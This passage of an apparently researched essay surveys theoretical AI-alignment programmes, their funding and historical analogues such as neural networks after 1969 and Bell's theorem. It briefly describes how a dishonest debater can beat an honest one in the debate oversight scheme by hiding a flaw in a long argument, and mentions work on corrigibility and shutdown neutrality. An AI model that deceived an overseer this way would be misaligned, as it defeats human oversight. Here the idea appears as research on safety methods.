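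Wentworth replied that his complaint was about which work became popular, not about how much of it was bad. The two agreed more than the post's title suggested. Wentworth said that if the field had ten times as much time as it seemed to have, research on the inner workings of networks might well be on course to solve the core problems.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped to organise the ILIAD conference, was uneasy about the praise for it. He thought mathematical theory was neglected and possibly crucial, but that it was silly to dismiss all other work. He defended several kinds of experimental work, including frightening demonstrations of what models can do, which he thought probably influenced policy more than long theoretical essays. He also worried that theorists who insulted the rest of the field would make it harder to win support for agent foundations. Someone agreed in reply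 that experimental work was valuable, but argued that an extra researcher would do more good in theory because so few people worked on it.

A later reviewer of Wentworth's post wrote that the field was growing every year, "including many agent foundations approaches", and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in the main training programme. The reviewer also thought much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a correct preference for problems that people can solve. The central disagreement is over this preference, which is sensible if the solutions to tractable problems add up to a solution of the whole. Wentworth and Soares thought they would not.

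### The case for experiments

In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI's safety staff later that year, argued that alignment research needed more experiments. He estimated that about 300 people worked on alignment, compared with perhaps 100,000 in machine learning as a whole, and thought many of the 300 were doing theory that had little to do with real systems. He was very sceptical that abstract work on decision theory would make AI safe. He also doubted ARC's search for formal explanations, because almost all progress in deep learning had come from experiment, often through crude tricks and intuition.

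He also thought the timing had changed. Five years earlier, researchers could mostly do only thought experiments about advanced AI, but now they could test ideas on capable models. As an example, he praised an attempt to detect, without human labels, whether a model was being honest. Human labels will stop working once people can no longer judge a model's answers, so the method addressed a future problem but could already be tested.

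Aschenbrenner was not satisfied with the experimental work either. He called it embarrassing that the best available plan was to improve training on human feedback step by step and then use AI to help supervise stronger AI. He wanted efforts costing billions of dollars and the best machine-learning researchers. He thought the shift towards experiments was right on the merits and justified whatever theory lost. His argument does not depend on any theorem about agent foundations, so it is a forecast of which methods will work, not evidence that theory had reached a dead end.

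Geoffrey Irving argued the opposing case in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and had been chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. By the time of the interview, he was chief scientist and co-founder of Resolution, a new non-profit for research on aligning superintelligence. He said that the companies' evidence all comes from systems that are not yet superintelligent, and that behaviour may change abruptly beyond that point. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, for instance, had learned by about 2022 to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horrible poems about racism.

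Irving described theory as one way to study a system that nobody can yet build. A researcher writes down a mathematical model of a very capable AI and asks whether a training method would still work on it. Irving's example was debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge so that the judge can reward the honest one. Beth Barnes tested the idea at OpenAI with human debaters arguing about physics problems that the judge had not seen. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake neither side could find. The honest debater could only say that something was probably wrong, and the dishonest one could answer that a real flaw would be easy to point out.

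People found this problem by experiment, which supports Aschenbrenner. But it is also easy to model mathematically, and Irving says nobody has a good solution. Experiments on present AI models would probably miss it, because the models' arguments break down after a few exchanges, but a superintelligent system could keep arguing. Aschenbrenner and Irving disagree mainly about how much we can learn from today's models about much stronger ones.

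### New money for theory

The clearest test of whether theory would grow with better funding came in July 2025, when UK AISI launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas the safety community "currently underrates". As its alignment team's agenda describes, its researchers break a proposed safety method into a chain of claims and leave the unproved steps as problems for outsiders. A mathematician can then work on one of those steps without first accepting a whole theory of AI risk.

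UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that its fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a contribution of $7.5 million for research and conceptual approaches outside the leading companies.

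The awards funded experiments as well as theory, but some went to the kind of people Wentworth wanted to recruit. Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, and her colleague Surya Ganguli are studying a training method designed to produce results that follow a known probability distribution, which would make them easier to predict. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are modelling how rules, incentives and information could shape an AI's behaviour, including what it should remember or forget. These were established academics in other subjects, so a lack of suitable people cannot be the only reason so little theory had been done.

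The project's questions differ from those of MIRI's old agenda. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* raises the questions of why training leads to one solution and not another, when a network that behaves well in training will misbehave elsewhere, and how to handle methods that guarantee good behaviour in all but a small fraction of cases. At a failure rate of one in a million, a system that makes a billion decisions would fail about a thousand times, and one failure might be enough for a disaster.

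One question does come directly from an older programme. The problem is to find a way to describe hypotheses that gives more weight to simple ones, as Hutter's AIXI does, but that a real computer could use to plan and to learn with a guaranteed limit on its regret. UK AISI cites Kosoy's work on this problem. Britain's other large funder of such theory, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has a £59 million programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also paid for theory, but in 2023 many of its grants went to groups working on evaluations, policy or experiments.

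The Alignment Project's future has become less certain. In February 2026, AISI promised to open a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Irving and several other members of the project's team had left to found Resolution, which began in June 2026 under the name Sequent.

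In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, over four times the size of Britain's Alignment Project fund at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it his organisation's biggest grant for technical AI safety. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and on the need for computing power.

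Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to combine theory with experiments and heavy use of AI. Its founders argue that theory makes automated research more useful, because a proof can show which of many machine-generated ideas are worth pursuing. Some of the founders come from Timaeus, which began in 2023 and studies neural networks with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that uses geometry to describe how models learn. Daniel Murfet, its head of research, gave up a tenured university post to do this work.

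These grants weaken the claim that the language-model boom deprived theory as a whole of funding. Donors now pay for theory on a scale that MIRI never reached, largely because capable neural networks exist and nobody can predict how stronger ones will behave. The older programmes benefit only where their questions can be restated as questions about learning systems, as Kosoy's can. The new money might even hurt work on decision theory or the shutdown problem, because Resolution is advertising for theorists who want to move quickly, and a programme with eight people would lose a quarter of its staff if Resolution hired two of them.

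## How the stalled programmes compare with slow fields in history

Agent foundations, corrigibility theory and impact measures have each had a handful of researchers for about a decade or less, and engineers do not routinely use their results. Neural networks and the foundations of quantum mechanics were marginal for longer and later became very important. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology also stayed small for decades but never became established sciences.

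### Neural networks after 1969

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell built the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort patterns by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. The US Office of Naval Research paid for it. A group under Bernard Widrow at Stanford and another at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built similar machines. By the early 1970s all three efforts had ended.

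For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that funding for neural networks ran short before the best-known criticism of them appeared. The SRI group stopped its neural network work in 1966, when its funding ended, and moved into robotics within symbolic AI, the rival approach, in which computers manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Widrow's group also turned to other work. Rosenblatt carried on but could not get the large grants he wanted. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research recalled that his office had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, while the defence agency ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff thought Rosenblatt never attracted that kind of money because he did not promise a large practical benefit.

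In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, partly because they thought the approach was wasting money and talent. They proved limits on machines with a single layer of adjustable connections. One difficult task is parity, deciding whether the number of active inputs is odd. The smallest case has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and a unit that answers "yes" when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta$. To answer "yes" only when exactly one input is active, the unit needs

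$$0 \le \theta, \qquad w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta.$$

The two middle conditions give $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is active, another detects that both are, and a third fires only if the first does and the second does not. But nobody had a good way to train machines with several layers. Minsky and Papert had an intuition that such machines would fail, but no proof. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block pointed this out in a 1970 review and complained that no perceptron enthusiast would consider the single-layer machine typical. Most AI researchers still took the book as a refutation of the whole approach. Rosenblatt died in a boating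 accident in 1971.

Olazaran attributes this reaction to the strength of symbolic AI, which had ARPA's support and the best access to digital computers. He belongs to a school of sociology that assumes evidence alone never settles a controversy, so he was likely to find social causes. His interviews also contain evidence of a technical cause. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time.

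A few people kept working on neural networks through the 1970s. Olazaran names twelve, in a list he calls incomplete, including Teuvo Kohonen and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan. Many of them worked closer to neuroscience and psychology than to AI, and the work was relatively strong in Europe. Christoph von der Malsburg published a model of how connections in the brain could organise themselves in 1973 and developed it with David Willshaw later in the decade. His work inspired a learning algorithm that Kohonen published in 1982. Minsky's later boast that ten years went by after his book without another significant paper on perceptrons was too harsh on neural networks as a whole.

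Neural network research revived in the 1980s through the Parallel Distributed Processing group, which drew on work from the 1970s, new interest in parallel computers, and symbolic AI's difficulty in modelling some mental abilities. The group also popularised back-propagation, which trains several layers by passing errors backwards through the network. The quiet period had lasted about fifteen years, but practical success took much longer. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) date the spectacular results in image recognition and translation to the years after 2010, some four decades after *Perceptrons*.

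### Quantum mechanics before and after Bell

In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics gives an incomplete description of the world. Most physicists thought the theory's founders had already answered such questions. In 1952 David Bohm proposed a version with "hidden variables", extra quantities that fix the result of each measurement in advance. Leading physicists dismissed it as metaphysics. It made the same predictions as the ordinary theory, so no experiment could settle the dispute.

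John Bell, a particle physicist at the CERN laboratory in Geneva, changed this with a theorem he published in 1965. Its later, testable version concerns two particles that fly apart. On each side a physicist chooses one of two measurements, and each measurement gives +1 or −1. Suppose the particles carry their answers with them, $A$ and $A'$ on the left and $B$ and $B'$ on the right, and the choice on one side cannot affect the result on the other. Then

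$$A(B - B') + A'(B + B')$$

is always 2 or −2, because one of the brackets is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The average over many pairs, $S$, must therefore lie between −2 and 2. For some settings quantum mechanics predicts a larger value, so physicists could now measure something that had seemed a matter of philosophical taste.

Hardly anyone noticed Bell's paper at first. Only three papers cited it before 1969, one by Bell himself and two that missed the point (Freire, *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory*, 2006). The total had reached 144 by 1982, and *An Unpublished Debate Brought to Light* (2019) puts it at about 13,300. A 1976 meeting at Erice in Sicily, which some participants saw as the turning point, brought together 36 people from 25 laboratories. Between 1973 and 1984, about 60 people wrote for *Epistemological Letters*, a mimeographed newsletter where they could argue without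 waiting for referees.

Most of those who kept going did not depend on the subject for their living. Bell made his reputation in particle physics and accelerator design. Abner Shimony, who helped turn Bell's theorem into an experiment, had posts in philosophy and physics. When the young French physicist Alain Aspect asked Bell about a new test, Bell first asked whether he had a permanent job. Aspect had one, and Freire (2022), in *Alain Aspect's experiments on Bell's theorem*, thinks this made a huge difference.

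John Clauser, who carried out the first test with Stuart Freedman in 1972, had no such protection. His former adviser warned potential employers against hiring him to do "junk science", and one department asked whether his experiments were real physics. This work never got him a faculty job, and he eventually turned to other subjects. In 2022 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Aspect and Anton Zeilinger.

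Freedman and Clauser's result agreed with quantum mechanics, but a Harvard experiment soon afterwards gave the opposite answer. The new tunable laser helped settle the disagreement because it could excite a chosen atomic state. The first tests had taken about 200 hours to collect their data, but in 1976 Edward Fry and Randall Thompson needed 80 minutes with the laser, and they confirmed quantum mechanics. In the most precise of Aspect's three experiments, published in 1981 and 1982, $S$ was 2.697 ± 0.015, above the limit of 2 and close to the predicted 2.70.

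Freire argues that theory and equipment were not enough and that physicists also had to change their attitude to the subject. The timing partly supports him, because Aspect felt accepted by leading French physicists by about 1978, before his main results. But Clauser and Fry had reported their agreement with quantum mechanics two years earlier, so the experiments may have caused part of the change. Other historians give outsiders some credit. According to *The Foundations of Quantum Mechanics in Post-War Italy's Cultural Context* (2020), David Kaiser thinks an informal group in Berkeley with New Age interests "planted the seeds" of quantum information science in the late 1970s.

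The field's success did not vindicate all of its pioneers. Clauser hoped his experiment would overturn quantum mechanics, but his results twice supported it. Research on foundations largely merged into quantum information science in the 1990s, and *"Philosophysics" at the University of Vienna* (2021) notes that the new work moved far from the realism that motivated many of the early dissenters.

### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

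Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) examines cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics, which began in the 1960s, is the preservation of people at very low temperatures after medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. By 2017 companies had preserved only about 250 people. Molecular nanotechnology, which Eric Drexler has promoted since the 1980s, is a proposal to build tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative largely excluded Drexler and funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which now makes up most of what people call nanotechnology.

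Both fields had committed supporters, and philanthropists kept them going. *California's Visioneers* (McCray, 2012) describes how futuristic ideas of this kind led to privately funded institutes and drew investment from technology entrepreneurs. Muehlhauser found that advocates of both fields wrote for the public before doing much technical work, and disparaged the neighbouring scientists who could have become their colleagues. Cryobiologists and chemists responded by shutting the advocates out. According to a history by a cryonics supporter, cryobiologists changed their society's rules to exclude people associated with cryonics and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

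Muehlhauser was very unsure that any of this mattered. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology may have stayed small simply because their central claims are doubtful. Nobody has revived a preserved person or built Drexler's general-purpose assembler, and neither field has had a turning point comparable to Bell's theorem or back-propagation.

### Rise and decline in publication records

Case histories cannot show what is typical, so some researchers have looked for patterns across many fields at once. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, collected about 1.46 million preprints in physics, mathematics, computer science, biology and finance, posted up to 2018. Authors had labelled each one with one or more of 175 subject categories. For each category the researchers calculated its share of all preprints in each year, and they fitted a curve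 known as the Gumbel distribution:

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\, e^{-(t-\alpha)/\beta}\; e^{-e^{-(t-\alpha)/\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since the category's first preprint, α is the year of the peak and β sets how spread out the curve is. The curve rises faster than it falls. If β is five years, a field has about 1% of its peak share ten years before the peak and 32% ten years after it. The curve fitted 66 of the 72 categories they analysed.

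Papers in young fields had about two authors on average, and those authors had published in about 17 categories over their careers. In late decline, the figures were 4.5 authors and eight categories. References to earlier preprints increased as a field aged, and papers had the most influence on later work shortly before the field's peak.

The safety theory programmes match part of this early profile. Most of their papers have few authors, and their researchers come from philosophy, mathematics, economics and computer science. But the match is weak evidence about their future, because Singh and colleagues studied only categories that were big enough to have their own label, had at least ten years of activity and had already passed a single clear peak. The data would therefore exclude fields that started the same way but never grew, and fields that rose twice, as neural networks did.

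A field's share of all preprints also exaggerates its decline, as it does for agent foundations. The total number of preprints doubled about every six years, so a field with constant output lost half its share in that time.

*Trends in condensed matter physics* (2012) found that new topics in the physics of solids and liquids spread within a few years but took decades to decay, and suggested that a short-lived "bubble" might decline differently. *How do scientific disciplines evolve in applied sciences?* (2019) found that condensed-matter physics as a whole took about 60 years to grow from its first paper in 1952 to its peak in 2012. By these standards, the main run of papers on impact measures, from 2018 to 2020, was unusually short, though it has too few papers to fit a curve to.

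### Comparing the safety programmes with the historical cases

The table compares the cases on four points. The entries for the safety programmes summarise the work described in earlier sections.

| Field | Did people stay? | Did results build on one another? | Did newcomers arrive? | What was missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 1969 to mid-1980s | A few, many outside AI | Yes, in several small lines | Few until the 1980s | A way to train several layers, and faster computers |
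| Quantum foundations, 1935 to 1982 | Mostly those with secure jobs | Yes, after 1965 | Yes, from about 1969 | A testable prediction, then a better laser |
| Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology | Yes | Little early technical work | Few scientists | A working demonstration |
| Agent foundations | Mostly, but without secure jobs | In places | A few | An agreed test |
| Corrigibility theory | Some, with a gap | Yes | Yes, since about 2022 | An accepted design, and tests on capable systems |
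| Impact measures | The leading authors left | Yes, until 2020 | Hardly any after 2020 | A comparison state without known faults |

Long commitment alone is weak evidence that a field will succeed, since supporters of cryonics have stayed for 60 years. The quantum case suggests that how researchers support themselves matters more. Bell could wait years for a reaction because CERN employed him for something else. Some corrigibility researchers are in a similar position because they hold university posts in which they also do other work, as Stuart Russell does at Berkeley. The agent foundations team's position was closer to Clauser's than to Bell's, because the team depended on one employer, MIRI, and had to look for grants when MIRI lost hope in the subject.

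Turner and Krakovna's move from impact measures to experiments on language models resembles the SRI group's move into robotics. In both cases researchers joined a larger, better-funded approach while a specific technical problem was still open. The SRI group left because its funding had ended, whereas Turner's and Krakovna's reasons are less clear. Grossberg, Kohonen and others also carried on neural network research in neighbouring subjects. Nobody has consistently done the same for impact measures, although the 2026 paper on scalable oversight took up one idea from that research.

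The best historical parallel is the series of Bell experiments, in which each step dealt with a known weakness in the one before. Clauser, Shimony and their co-authors made Bell's theorem testable in 1969, Freedman and Clauser tested it, Fry repeated the test with a better light source, and Aspect switched the measurement settings while the particles were in flight to close a loophole in the earlier tests. Research on corrigibility is similar, because later designs try to meet requirements that the 2015 design did not meet. Work on impact measures progressed in the same way and faster, with each new baseline fixing a fault in the last, but the sequence ended after two years.

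Agent foundations has a more mixed record of later work building on earlier results. Kosoy's results on infra-Bayesianism build on one another, but the theories of natural latents and condensation do not use logical induction. Similarly, in quantum foundations, Bohm inspired Bell, but Bell's theorem did not extend Bohm's model. A later breakthrough therefore need not use the earlier result directly.

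Newcomers need problems they can finish. Minsky thought his book with Papert had discouraged students by settling all the easy questions and leaving them nothing to do. The Bell experiments gave doctoral students such as Freedman and Richard Holt a thesis topic with a definite answer. In corrigibility theory, an outsider can take one of the five requirements and try to satisfy it, which may help explain why philosophers such as Thornley and Neth have joined. Agent foundations has conferences and a small fellowship, but its main questions are harder to divide into problems a newcomer could finish.

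Money can also bring in newcomers. Muehlhauser's main case study is bioethics, which received an estimated $10–20 million from philanthropists and other funders from the late 1960s through the 1970s. One of its institutes had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, and by 1984, 84% of schools did. But courts, hospitals and government commissions already wanted answers to bioethical questions, while AI companies have shown much less demand for safety theorists' work on decision theory or impact measures.

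Neural networks lacked a training method and quantum foundations lacked a testable prediction, so both fields revived after a specific technical advance. Researchers working on impact measures, by contrast, had games for testing them almost from the start, including SafeLife, but no formula that behaved well in all the simple examples. This gap is more precise than the one in agent foundations, and in principle a single good idea could fill it.

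Corrigibility theory recently gained a test when Thornley and colleagues began training agents to be neutral about how long they run. The test is less decisive than Bell's because it uses simple agents and small language models, while the theory is about systems that do not yet exist. Agent foundations has no comparable test, and the closest would probably be a search for natural latents inside trained networks.

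Researchers also had to present their questions in a form that funders would accept. Reviewers of Fry's first grant application told the US National Science Foundation not to waste money on "fruitless pursuits". He then applied elsewhere, describing his experiment mainly as a general technique for measuring light from atoms, with the test of Bell's theorem as one use among several. Kosoy's work gets British public money partly because it is also about what learning systems can guarantee. Research on the shutdown problem could fairly easily be presented as a way to train agents that people can interrupt, but decision theory would be much harder to present in a form that funders would accept.

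### Hindsight, short records and small numbers

Ten years is a short time by these standards. Quantum foundations in 1960 and neural networks in 1979 were both small fields with little recognition and no obvious prospects. The three safety programmes are younger than quantum foundations was when Bell published his theorem, about 30 years after Einstein's paper. Better data would not help much with forecasting. According to *Self-sustaining fields literature review*, simple measures can predict a scientific area's growth up to about three years ahead with some accuracy, but forecasts beyond five years look quite difficult.

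This objection could be made in defence of cryonics as well as corrigibility theory, so age alone is not enough to choose between them. It also does not address MIRI's worry that the theory will come too late, because Bell's theorem had no deadline.

A more serious difficulty is that historians wrote about these cases because of how they turned out. Neural networks attracted Olazaran because he considers a scientific dispute especially interesting to study when the losing side later returns. Bell's story is well known because it ended in a Nobel Prize and a new technology. Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk and partly because good sources were available. None of these histories gives the proportion of small, neglected fields that eventually succeed, and that proportion may be very low. Denicoff had often heard researchers who lost their funding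 insist that they needed just one more year or one more million dollars, and no historian has written about most of them.

The four points therefore show what recovery looked like in two fields, but they can't be used to estimate the odds that a third will recover. They are more useful for finding particular weaknesses, such as the lack of secure jobs in agent foundations or of anyone to continue work on impact measures.

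The programmes are also so small that chance could explain much of their record. Suppose each member of a group of eight has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, for reasons unrelated to the research. The probability that at least two people, a quarter of the group, leave in the same year is about 34%. A field of 600 people with the same departure rate would almost never lose a quarter of its members in a year. The gap in corrigibility papers between about 2018 and 2022 could have resulted from a few people finishing their doctorates, changing jobs or becoming interested in something else.
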